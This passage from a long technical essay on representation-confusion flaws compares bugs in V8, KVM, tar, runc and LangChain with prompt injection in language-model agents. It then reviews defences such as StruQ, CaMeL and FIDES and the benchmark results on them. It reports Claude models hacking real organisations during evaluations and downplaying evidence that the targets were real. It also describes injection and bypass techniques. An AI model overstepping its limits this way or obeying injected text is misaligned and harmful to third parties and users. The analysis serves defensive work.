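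An agent doesn't need any of this skill if its operators leave a way out. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six of these runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

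The models were taking part in "capture the flag" exercises, where the aim is to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. They were told in their instructions that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises. Claude reached the internet "via an open path", in Anthropic's words, and mostly used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, to break into the real systems.

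Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, in a set of records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The same partner had built all four environments, and all four had the same sort of misconfiguration.

In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It changed its assessment after a fuller investigation found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. When the researchers replayed parts of one incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The misconfiguration therefore let the models reach real systems but only partly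 explains what they did there. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a sixth case, counting Hugging Face's, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions during a test. This was not an isolation failure, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

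### How much of the record involves representation confusion

We can make a rough estimate from the six incidents if we separate how a model reached the outside world from how it then entered other people's systems.

| Whose test | Incidents | How the model reached outside systems | Possible representation confusion in those systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | It left its test environment | Both flaws in Hugging Face's loader |
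| Anthropic | 4 | A misconfiguration left the network open | A database attack in one incident, and perhaps a package scanner in another |
| AISI | 1 | The testers had allowed internet access | None described |

Misconfiguration caused four of the six incidents. That share probably overstates how common the problem is, because all four came from one partner's environments. If they count as a single mistake, the share falls to one in three.

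Representation confusion is certain in one of the six incidents, and a generous definition adds two of Anthropic's cases. In one, the model used SQL injection, a well-known attack in which a database reads part of a visitor's text as a command. In the other, Claude published a malicious software package, and a security company's scanner installed it to check it for malware. Installing the package ran its code, which the scanner was only supposed to examine. A reasonable estimate is therefore between a sixth and a half, with the lower figure easier to defend. The estimate excludes flaws such as Januscape, where KVM reused a cached page table in the wrong role, because a disclosed flaw is not an incident.

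OpenAI has also found a few cases where its models used exposed passwords to log in to accounts on other services. It has not published a full count, but including these cases would lower the share further, because those services interpreted the passwords correctly.

The share does not measure severity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. In Anthropic's most serious incident, by comparison, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. One severe case does not establish that representation confusion generally leads to worse damage, and the record is incomplete. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it had managed to contact two of the organisations involved, and neither had noticed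 the intrusion.

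## Language model input: instructions and data in one stream of text

In the cases so far, engineers could find and change the code that gave data the wrong meaning. This is harder with a language model, because no line of code determines which parts of the input the model treats as instructions.

### How the input is put together

A harness stores an agent's conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four roles: system (the developer's instructions), user (the request), assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool (the results of tool calls). Before each step, software puts markers around the messages to show their roles, joins them into one string and splits it into tokens. If the developer's instructions take up 800 tokens, the request 40 and a web page 5,000, the model receives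 one sequence of 5,840 tokens, plus a few for the markers.

The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is, given all the earlier ones:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The formula has no separate place for instructions. A role marker is one or more tokens in the sequence, and like any other token, it can only change the probabilities. In V8's pointer tables, by contrast, a wrong type tag makes the address unusable.

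*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how role markers began as a formatting trick. Early language models only continued the text they received, so a model given "What is 1+1?" might produce another question. Users began typing labels such as "User" and "Assistant" into their prompts so that the most likely continuation would be an answer. Developers later replaced these labels with reserved markers, which their software inserts, and also used the markers to indicate authority. A system message outranks a user's message, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions.

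Developers teach models these rules by training them on conversations where some low-ranking text contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. A trained model usually ignores such instructions in new text too, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will.

Ye and colleagues tested what models learn from the markers. They put identical passages of web text inside each of five role markers (the four above and one for the model's private reasoning) and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish the roles. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then labelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models, the probe still rated these messages 76–88% likely to be user text and at most 20% likely to be tool output. The models apparently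 recognised a user's message mainly by how it was written.

In another 1,000 trials, the researchers tried to make an agent upload a private file. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the injected text least like a user's message, and 70% of the time when it rated the text most like one. This is fairly strong evidence that models infer a text's role from its style, although the four models tested were small or medium-sized, and larger ones may separate roles better.

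### Prompt injection and type confusion

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text into the data that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The user is often the victim, unlike in jailbreaking, where users try to make a model break its developer's rules. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that uses a model to score job applications. An applicant adds a line in tiny type that asks the model for top marks. Filters for harmful content would probably miss it, because the request is harmless in itself.

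Chen and colleagues compare this to a weakness in early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2,600 Hz tone on the same channel as the callers' voices. People learned to make free calls by playing the tone into the handset, for example with a toy whistle. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, which gave prompt injection its name (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). The reliable fix for databases is to send the command and the data separately, so that nothing in the data can become part of the command.

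Prompt injection resembles type confusion because in both cases a system treats untrusted data as trusted. V8 can use a number chosen by a web page's author as a memory address, and an agent can treat a sentence from that author as a request from the user. Ye and colleagues call the agent's error "role confusion".

A block of memory has one correct type, which a program can record and check, and JSON's grammar determines whether a quotation mark ends a string. But no such rule determines whether a sentence is an instruction, which can depend on what the user asked for. If an invoice includes the words "please pay by Friday", they are only information if the user wanted a summary, and closer to an instruction if the user asked the agent to deal with the invoice. Users sometimes want an agent to follow outside text, such as a to-do list.

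n8n's developers fixed their filter by adding a runtime check that a property name was a string. A language model combines all its tokens in billions of small calculations, and nobody has identified a step where a programmer could add a comparable check. A harness can delete forged role markers from a web page, much as LangChain now escapes its reserved key, but the model may still follow instructions in text that contains no markers.

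### StruQ: training on separate channels

Chen and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to give language models the same separation that databases have. With their system, StruQ, an application supplies its instruction and its data separately. A front end deletes any reserved markers from the data, then joins the two parts with genuine markers. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can bring together the pieces of another. (Deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab".)

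The result is still a single sequence, so the model has to learn what the markers mean. Suppose a training example has an instruction p, some data d and a correct response r. The researchers left half of the examples unchanged. In about a quarter, they added the instruction and data from another example, p′ and d′, to the end of the data:

(p, d + p′ + d′) → r

The correct response is still r. If p asks for a summary of a letter and p′ asks for a translation of a recipe, the model learns to summarise the letter and ignore the translation request. The remaining examples also contained imitation markers.

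The researchers trained two small open models this way and tested them on 208 tasks, adding a request to print a certain word to each task's data. The attack succeeded if the model printed it:

| Type of attack | Llama-7B | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful hand-written attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Written by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
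| Optimised using the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The quality of the models' answers changed little. On 805 general tasks, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older model. Llama's share of wins rose from 67.2% to 67.6%, and Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. But the test covered only single answers from models without tools, so it doesn't measure how many tasks an agent would complete.

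StruQ doesn't protect against an attacker who adapts, as the last row of the table suggested. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that bypassed a combination of StruQ and the "instruction hierarchy" with a 100% success rate. The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI used in GPT-4o mini, extends StruQ's idea to several levels of authority, including tool output. The later work also bypassed 12 other defences that only make attacks less likely to succeed.

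### CaMeL: planning first and tracking values

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, limits what can happen if a model follows injected text. It builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023 that uses two language models. One, the planner, reads only the user's request and decides which tools to use. The other, the quarantined model, reads documents and web pages but has no tools. The planner refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without reading them.

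DeepMind's researchers noticed a gap in this pattern. Text in a document can't change which tools the plan uses, but it can change the values passed to them. If the plan is to email a file to an address found in meeting notes, anyone who can edit the notes can choose the address.

CaMeL therefore also tracks values. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Each security policy is a Python function that receives a proposed tool call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

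Suppose a user asks an agent to send a payslip to an accountant, whose email address is in a shared document. The plan might look like this:

```
contacts = read_file("contacts")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's email address", contacts)
payslip = read_file("payslip")
send_email(to=address, attachment=payslip)
```

The interpreter would label the values roughly as follows:

| Value | Source | Trusted? | Who may read it |
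|---|---|---|---|
| contacts | A document that several colleagues can edit | No | The whole office |
| address | Derived from contacts | No | The whole office |
| payslip | The user's private folder | Yes | Only the user |

The quarantined model might return accounts@example.com. The address is well formed, so it would pass a format check, and it may well be the right one. But because it came from an untrusted document, it keeps the "untrusted" label wherever the program uses it. If a policy allows private files to go only to trusted addresses, the interpreter will block the email or ask the user before sending it. If the user had typed the same address in the request, the interpreter would have labelled it trusted and sent the payslip.

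Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the original version has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded when CaMeL was tested on all 629 combinations of a task and an attack. CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The adapter that connected it to the benchmark may have lowered this score, and the paper presents a rival system, which completed 59.

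Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the effect of CaMeL's policies separately from that of its two-model design. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times, with and without attacks. Some of the attacked runs never finished, so the totals in the last column differ:

| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
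| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Keeping the planner away from untrusted text stopped nearly every attack by itself, partly because about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that the plan would never include. The policies stopped the few that remained but reduced task completion by about 30 percentage points. The benchmark may understate the policies' benefit because its attacks are fixed. An attacker who knew the design would probably try to change the values passed to the planned tool calls, which only the policies protect.

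CaMeL has other limits. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that users who face constant requests for approval will start agreeing to everything. CaMeL also relies on its interpreter to track the labels correctly, and Garby and colleagues found places where it failed to do so.

Each policy also checks only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. No single call breaks this rule, so a check on individual calls cannot enforce it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs and sends the planner an example of any path that would break a rule. It may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

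### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

CaMeL's planner sets its plan before any tool returns a result, which makes it hard to handle tasks where the next step depends on a document's contents. Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, uses similar labels but lets the planner choose each step as it goes.

Every piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a set of permitted readers. If the agent derives a value z from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are trusted, and

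readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The conversation also has a label. In a simple agent, the conversation becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads a web page, and the policies then block most consequential actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but then the conversation becomes untrusted.

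FIDES can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. Suppose the planner's next step depends on whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy could reasonably pass it to the planner. The email's author may be able to make the answer wrong, but can't fit a new instruction into it. Costa and colleagues didn't test this feature because most of the test tasks didn't need it.

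Under FIDES's two basic policies, a consequential action must come from a trusted context, and every recipient of data must be allowed to read it. Some tools need to satisfy only one of these policies. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies such labels to a command shell for agents, explains that these tools can send private data to someone outside its list of readers, but only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision. In the payslip example, the accountant isn't on the payslip's list of readers, so the address has to come from the user.

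Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the policies off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With them on, none succeeded against either, though the researchers first excluded a few cases that the benchmark had counted as successes, such as tool calls that the policies had in fact blocked. The advantage of FIDES over a basic agent with the same policies is therefore mainly in the number of tasks it can complete:

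| Tasks completed without an attack | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

In the travel tasks, the policies allowed many tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text had little benefit. GPT-4o also often handled the variables badly. With o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of these tasks.

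The perfect security score depends partly on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. In a real deployment, the operator doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use and has to decide whether to trust, for example, a file name or the title of a calendar entry.

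FIDES also doesn't prevent indirect leaks. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the private data behind those calls. An email can still cause the quarantined model to write a false or empty summary, because the policies restrict where a value may go but don't check whether it is true. Kolluri and colleagues add that FIDES and CaMeL both assume tools are trustworthy, so neither protects against malicious instructions in a tool's description.

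### Results from 2026

Recent models still follow injected instructions. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark, covers 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs on long agent tasks. A "substantial fraction" of the attacks affected the agent's behaviour, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Models rarely refused an injected request explicitly. Filters designed for chat conversations worked poorly on text hidden in an agent's environment. Strengthening the agent's own instructions helped more than any other single defence tested, but its effect on ordinary work varied between models.

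A low success rate for known attacks can make a model seem safer than it is. In one test by Ye and colleagues, which included models from the GPT-5 family, ordinary injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model. When the researchers made the injected text resemble text from a more trusted role, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they tested ten defences on five models. Their attacking program revised its text after each attempt, based only on whether earlier versions had succeeded. One filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the revised attacks. Some defences that restrict an agent's actions were much more effective against these attacks. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user made a vague request that left the choice of action to a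 document than when the user named the action.

Kolluri and colleagues question whether completed tasks are the right measure of what these designs cost. Many agents already ask a person before each consequential action, and labels can show which of those requests are unnecessary. They compared four agents using OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo:

| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
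|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Basic with labels | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59% |

The researchers built Prudentia as an addition to FIDES. Its planner knows the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that complies. It can also ask a person to approve a whole document. An emailed list of ten jobs then needs one approval instead of ten, but the agent will trust everything in the list, including anything the person overlooked. The researchers assume that people always reject injected actions, which is optimistic because they also warn that frequent requests make people careless.

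Garby and colleagues developed an agent, Randori, whose interpreter comes with a computer-checked proof that it tracks labels correctly. Randori's planner can accept certain untrusted data before reading it. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

Both failures were on the same task. The user had told the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the researchers removed the planner's ability to accept untrusted data, Randori blocked the attack but could no longer do the task. The user had asked the agent to follow the file, so labelling the file as untrusted could not show whether the payment was the one the user wanted.

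## What the cases share, where they differ and which repairs lasted

In every case except language models, engineers could repair the code, so we can compare the mistakes, the repairs and what happened afterwards.

Official labels are a poor basis for the comparison because they often name only the result of a flaw, as NVD's *CVE-2026-53359 Detail* does for KVM. This table goes by the cause instead:

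| Case | What crossed the boundary | What gave it its meaning | Missing check | Main repair | Related flaws afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | Objects made by a page's script | The compiler's record of earlier types | A type or bounds check that the compiler had removed | Confinement to one memory region | Yes, in V8 and in the code around the region |
| Chrome handles | A number in a message | Windows, when the browser duplicated it | A test for every reserved value | Refusal of all reserved values | Yes, in Firefox and again in Chrome |
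| KVM | A guest's page tables | The role stored with each shadow page | A comparison of roles | Comparison of the frame number, then of the role | Yes, Zapscape |
| Container images | A JSON document | A header from the registry | Agreement between header and document | A type field inside the document | None in the advisories |
| Tar archives | A file with two stated sizes | The library that unpacked it | Preference for the newer size | That preference, with stricter boundary checks | Yes, in several libraries |
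| runc | A path | The kernel, at each lookup | Confirmation that the path led to the intended file | Safer lookups and a review of every write | Yes, after an earlier, partial fix |
| enclave-vm and vm2 | Live host objects | JavaScript's links between objects | A conversion or wrapper on every route | Cleaning or wrapping the objects | Yes, repeatedly |
| n8n | A property name | JavaScript's property lookup | A runtime test for a string | That test, then a separate engine | Yes, in both engines |
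| LangChain | A dictionary with a reserved key | The loader | Escaping of the key | A wrapper that marks ordinary data | Yes, in May 2026 |
| Hugging Face | Dataset files | The dataset loader | Limits on references and templates | Closing both routes | None disclosed |
| Language models | Text from documents and web pages | The model | No exact check exists | Labels and policies outside the model | Yes, as attackers adapt |

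Related flaws followed in nine of the eleven cases, partly because a published flaw gives researchers a place to look. Chrome's March 2025 flaw prompted the search that uncovered a related one in Firefox. Mozilla's statement, reproduced in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-2857*, says that Firefox developers identified "a similar pattern" in their own code after the attack on Chrome. The two cases with no related flaws may have had less scrutiny. Hugging Face's loader, for instance, runs on the company's own servers, where outsiders can't freely test a repair.

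### Three candidate causes

A common cause should do more than describe the cases. Removing it should have prevented the flaw, and it should leave some cases out.

**Meaning decided in two places** fits seven of the eleven cases: Chrome's handles, container images, tar archives, runc, n8n, LangChain and Hugging Face. It passes the removal test fairly well. If a scanner unpacks an archive and passes on the files, only one program interprets the archive, so a disagreement about sizes no longer matters. Chrome could not take over Windows' interpretation of a handle, so its engineers instead made it reject every value that the two might interpret differently. This candidate's weakness is that it is too broad. Almost every program passes data to another, usually without trouble, so engineers can use it to decide where to look but not to identify what is wrong.

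**Identity checked only in part** is a narrower pattern. KVM compared a shadow page's frame number but not its role. An image's digest determined the document's bytes but not its type, and an early fix to runc confirmed that a file was a genuine /proc file but not that it was the right one. In all three cases, the wrong object passed because the check left out a property that distinguished it from the right one. Engineers can address this by listing everything that later code assumes about an object and checking all of it.

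**Control signals mixed with data** covers LangChain's reserved key, tar headers, the template in Hugging Face's configuration field and a language model's input. Chrome's handle flaw is a less obvious example. Windows uses the same range of numbers for table entries and for reserved meanings such as "the current thread". Separate type codes, like those in LangGraph's checkpoints, would have prevented LangChain's confusion. Separating the signals from the data in tar would require replacing the format, and nobody has yet done it reliably inside a language model.

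These causes overlap, and two cases fit none of them well. When V8's compiler specialised a function for one type, its assumption was usually right at the time, but the object later changed and the check that would have detected the change was gone. Timing also explains the double fetches around V8's sandbox and the Zapscape flaw in KVM. In enclave-vm and vm2, JavaScript followed an object's links as designed, and the mistake was giving a script an object whose links reached so much. Calling this a disagreement between the host and the script about the object would stretch the definition to cover nearly any security flaw. Outdated checks and excess privilege explain these cases better, and neither is unique to representation confusion.

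### Blocking a value or removing a class

The checks in Chrome and n8n blocked known bad values but let similar ones through. Chrome's message code rejected −1 before the 2025 attack, but the attackers used −2. n8n's filter blocked a list of dangerous names, but researchers got past it with a value that wasn't a string.

Other repairs remove a whole class of values. V8 turns any 64-bit number into an address inside its sandbox. Chromium's handle object can't hold any pseudo handle, including undocumented ones. KVM now compares the entire role, so its developers don't have to work out which differences are dangerous.

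Class repairs, which address a whole class of flaws, seem to last longer, although most are too recent for much confidence. n8n's separate engine has had a flaw, but it was less damaging than those in the old engine. A class repair can also cover fewer flaws than it appears to. Comparing roles did not address Zapscape, in which KVM copied a role it should not have. The second flaw in Chrome's handle passing may or may not have been the same kind as the first.

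Engineers often choose a repair based on how much it would disrupt existing software. Removing pseudo handles from Firefox's messages caused little disruption. In the bug report by mccr8, the request to ship the fix lists the risk as low, since "behavior should only change in exploited situation". For container images, a compulsory type field would have made existing images invalid, so the field stayed optional.

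### Language-theoretic security

Engineers in these cases mostly discovered each class after an incident. Language-theoretic security (LangSec) tries to rule out such classes during format design. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues treat a program's valid inputs as a language in the mathematical sense, a set of permitted sequences of symbols. The designer should define that set exactly. Before acting on an input, the program should check all of it with a recogniser, code that accepts members of the set and rejects everything else.

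The language should also be as simple as its job allows. Simplicity here means how powerful a machine has to be to recognise it:

- **Regular languages** need only a finite-state machine, which has a fixed amount of memory. Fixed-length packets are an example.
- **Context-free languages** allow nesting, such as JSON's lists within lists, so the machine also needs a stack to keep track of what is still open.
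- **Turing-complete languages** can express any computation, and no general procedure can decide which inputs are valid. The database language SQL crossed this line when it gained a clause for recursive queries.

A program can prove that two parsers agree if the language they parse is simple enough. Suppose the parsers are finite-state machines, one with 40 states and the other with 50. When they run side by side on the same input, they can be in at most 40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations of states. The program can check every combination that some input reaches. If none has one machine accepting and the other rejecting, the machines accept exactly the same inputs, however long. Procedures also exist for context-free languages that a deterministic machine can parse. No general procedure exists for more complicated classes, so Sassaman and colleagues advise against using them wherever security depends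 on two parsers agreeing.

Certificates used to verify a website's identity show the danger of two programs interpreting the same data differently. When a certificate contained several names, the OpenSSL library returned only the first, while Internet Explorer also accepted later ones. An attacker could therefore have obtained a certificate under one name and used it to impersonate another site.

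Even parsers that accept the same inputs can interpret them differently. For example, two JSON parsers can both accept an object with a duplicate key but report different values for that key. A theorem in *Certified Splitting* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It covers tokenizers, which cut text into pieces before a parser interprets them, and assumes that each tokenizer takes the longest piece it can. If one tokenizer recognizes the pieces "a" and "b" and another also recognizes "ab", the first cuts the text "ab" in two and the second leaves it whole. For any two regular sets of pieces, a procedure can decide whether the two tokenizers would cut some text differently and, if so, produce an example. The procedure compares only where the cuts fall, so it would not catch the duplicate-key disagreement.

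Gaps in a standard cause trouble even when its language is simple. *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages*, a 2017 slide deck, attributes parser differentials to incomplete specifications and calls a design "doomed" if more than one module or programmer is involved. The cases support this, since the JSON standard leaves open how to treat duplicate keys, and the image standard had dropped the field that identified a document's type.

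Researchers have begun to apply the approach to AI agents. *CBCL* (2026) presents a language for messages between agents. The agents can extend the language while running, within limits meant to keep it easy to recognise.

### When the format is already fixed

One objection is that engineers rarely get to choose their formats. In *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022) note that nobody can use Google's Protocol Buffers to read the headers of TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, because a 1981 standard dictates the headers' layout.

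Compatibility has also shaped how programmers treat invalid input. The TCP standard advised them to "be liberal in what you accept from others", and this became a general rule known as Postel's Law. Sassaman and colleagues argue that it helped different systems work together but made their behaviour less consistent. Once a popular program tolerates a mistake, others have to tolerate it too. Several web servers, for example, implemented an encryption standard incorrectly to work with Internet Explorer.

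A program doesn't have to accept everything a format permits. An application that takes database queries from users probably needs only a small part of SQL, and its developers can define that part and generate a parser for it. Microsoft did something similar in its virtual machine software, Hyper-V. One message format originally allowed padding before the data. The engineers decided that padding was wasteful and now require the data to start at byte 12, right after three four-byte fields. The change doesn't affect senders that never used padding.

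Narrowing a format works best when one organisation controls both the sender and the receiver, or at least knows what its senders produce. Microsoft could narrow a proprietary format, but the maintainers of the container image standard had to consider images made by everyone else's tools. Where narrowing is impossible, engineers can still describe the existing format precisely and generate the parser from that description.

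### EverParse: parsers with proofs

EverParse, from Microsoft Research, does this for binary formats. A programmer describes a message in a C-like notation, including rules that connect its fields. The tool checks the description, generates C code and produces a machine-checked proof about it.

Take a message with two unsigned 32-bit numbers, x and y, where y must be at least 10 more than x. The obvious rule is

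y − x ≥ 10

If x is 5 and y is 3, y − x should be −2, but unsigned arithmetic has no negative numbers. The result wraps around to 2³² − 2 = 4,294,967,294, and the message passes. EverParse rejects this rule until the programmer adds an earlier check that x ≤ y.

Swamy and colleagues prove four main properties of the generated code:

- It never accesses memory improperly.
- Its arithmetic never overflows or wraps around.
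- It accepts only messages that match the description.
- It never reads the same byte twice.

The last property matters because a guest can share memory with the host and change a message while the host is checking it. A host that reads the message in a single pass sees only one version, which the guest could have sent anyway. At least within the parser, this rules out the kind of double fetch that researchers found around V8's sandbox.

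The underlying theory also excludes some ambiguity, because the proof requires each parser to be injective, meaning that two different encodings can't produce the same value. JSON lacks this property, since an empty object means the same with or without a space between its braces. EverParse's libraries can also be used to prove that saving and loading reverse each other on valid data, which includes the equation L(S(x)) = x that LangChain's reserved key broke. The Hyper-V work used only the parsers. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) covers both parsing and serializing for CBOR, a binary data format, and generates verified code in C and Rust.

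Microsoft put the parsers into Hyper-V's virtual switch, which moves network packets between virtual machines and the network card. The switch runs in the host's kernel, so a parsing mistake there could expose the whole machine. The parsers' C code, more than 23,000 lines, was generated from about 5,000 lines of description in 82 seconds on a laptop. Microsoft allowed at most 2% more processor cycles per byte, and the new parsers met that limit. In some configurations they were slightly faster than the handwritten code, which had made extra copies of the data.

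Testers found no bugs in the generated parsers. Several fuzzers became ineffective because the parsers rejected nearly all their input, so Microsoft's engineers began using the formal descriptions to help the fuzzers produce valid messages.

The proof doesn't cover the rest of the switch, which still has to use an accepted message correctly. After a parser approves some messages, ordinary C code uses the type field to determine how to interpret the contents, and a mistake there could bring type confusion back. The proof also depends on the tools that check it and translate the result into C. Ramananandro, one of EverParse's developers, shows in a talk that experts still write the description and connect the parser to existing software by hand.

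The most important of these limits is probably that EverParse depends on a correct description of the data. If someone had described Chrome's handle field as "any 32-bit integer", EverParse would have generated a parser that matched the description and accepted −2. To rule that value out, the person writing the description would need to know what Windows does with it.

### What memory-safe languages prevent

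EverParse needs specialists, whereas thousands of programmers already use Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The ratio is about 5,000 to 1, though Google more cautiously describes it as more than 1,000 to 1. One bug is too few to give a precise rate, and researchers have had much longer to examine the older code, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

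About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. The near-miss was an overflow in an image library. Android's memory allocator puts inaccessible pages around large blocks of memory, which would have stopped attackers from exploiting the overflow.

Rust can also make the remaining bugs less harmful. In December 2025, Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2025), announced the first CVE for Rust code in the kernel. The bug could cause a crash but did not let an attacker exploit corrupted memory. The kernel's C code received 159 CVEs that day, but the counts are not a fair comparison because Linux contains far more C than Rust.

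In nine of the eleven cases in the table, no program corrupted memory. The cases all involve confusion about what data means, so they are not a random sample, but they show the kind of errors that memory-safe languages don't prevent. The tar libraries were already written in Rust, and CyberScoop reports that Edera considered the flaw in them a logic error and easy to exploit.

The two exceptions are V8 and KVM, where Rust would have helped only partly. In V8, Rust can't check the machine code that the JavaScript compilers generate. The V8 team says that removing those compilers and writing the rest of the engine in a memory-safe language could work, but would make demanding calculations 1.5 to 10 times slower, or more. In KVM, Rust might have caught the use-after-free. But page tables are raw memory that the processor reads directly, so programmers would probably have had to write much of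 that code in unsafe blocks.

*Does Safe == Secure?* (2025) examined 135 security advisories about safe Rust, the part of the language that the compiler checks. It found four main groups of problems: logic errors such as poor input validation, misuse of other libraries and settings, compiler bugs, and incorrect annotations that bypassed the language's guarantees. Some of the logic errors still led to memory corruption.

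A large rewrite provides a more practical test. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, adopted Rust versions of the basic commands for handling files and text, and hired the security company Zellic to audit them. Canonical's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues of varying severity, most of which the developers have since fixed. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reports that 44 of them received CVE numbers. Canonical kept the older GNU versions of three commands, cp, mv and rm, in Ubuntu 26.04 because the Rust versions had race conditions, in which somebody changes what a file's name refers to after the program checks it but before the program uses it. runc had the same problem with paths, and Rust's compiler can't detect it because the change happens in the file system, outside the program.

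## Designing the interface between an AI agent and its host

The developers of an agent usually write both the harness and the small program inside the sandbox that answers it, so unlike the maintainers of tar libraries or the container image standard, they can choose the format of the messages between the two. Past flaws suggest several rules for such a format. Each has a drawback, and some work only when one developer controls both ends.

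### Rules for messages

Messages between the host and the sandbox should contain only data. This would have prevented enclave-vm's first flaw, but it requires programmers to write a conversion for each kind of object. The host also can't send functions to the sandbox, so code in the sandbox has to send a request and wait whenever it needs something done outside.

Each value should have only one permitted encoding (a canonical encoding), with a fixed order of fields, fixed spacing and one way to write each number. Let D(m) be the value that the receiver decodes from a message m, and let E(v) be the permitted encoding of a value v. The receiver accepts m only if

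E(D(m)) = m

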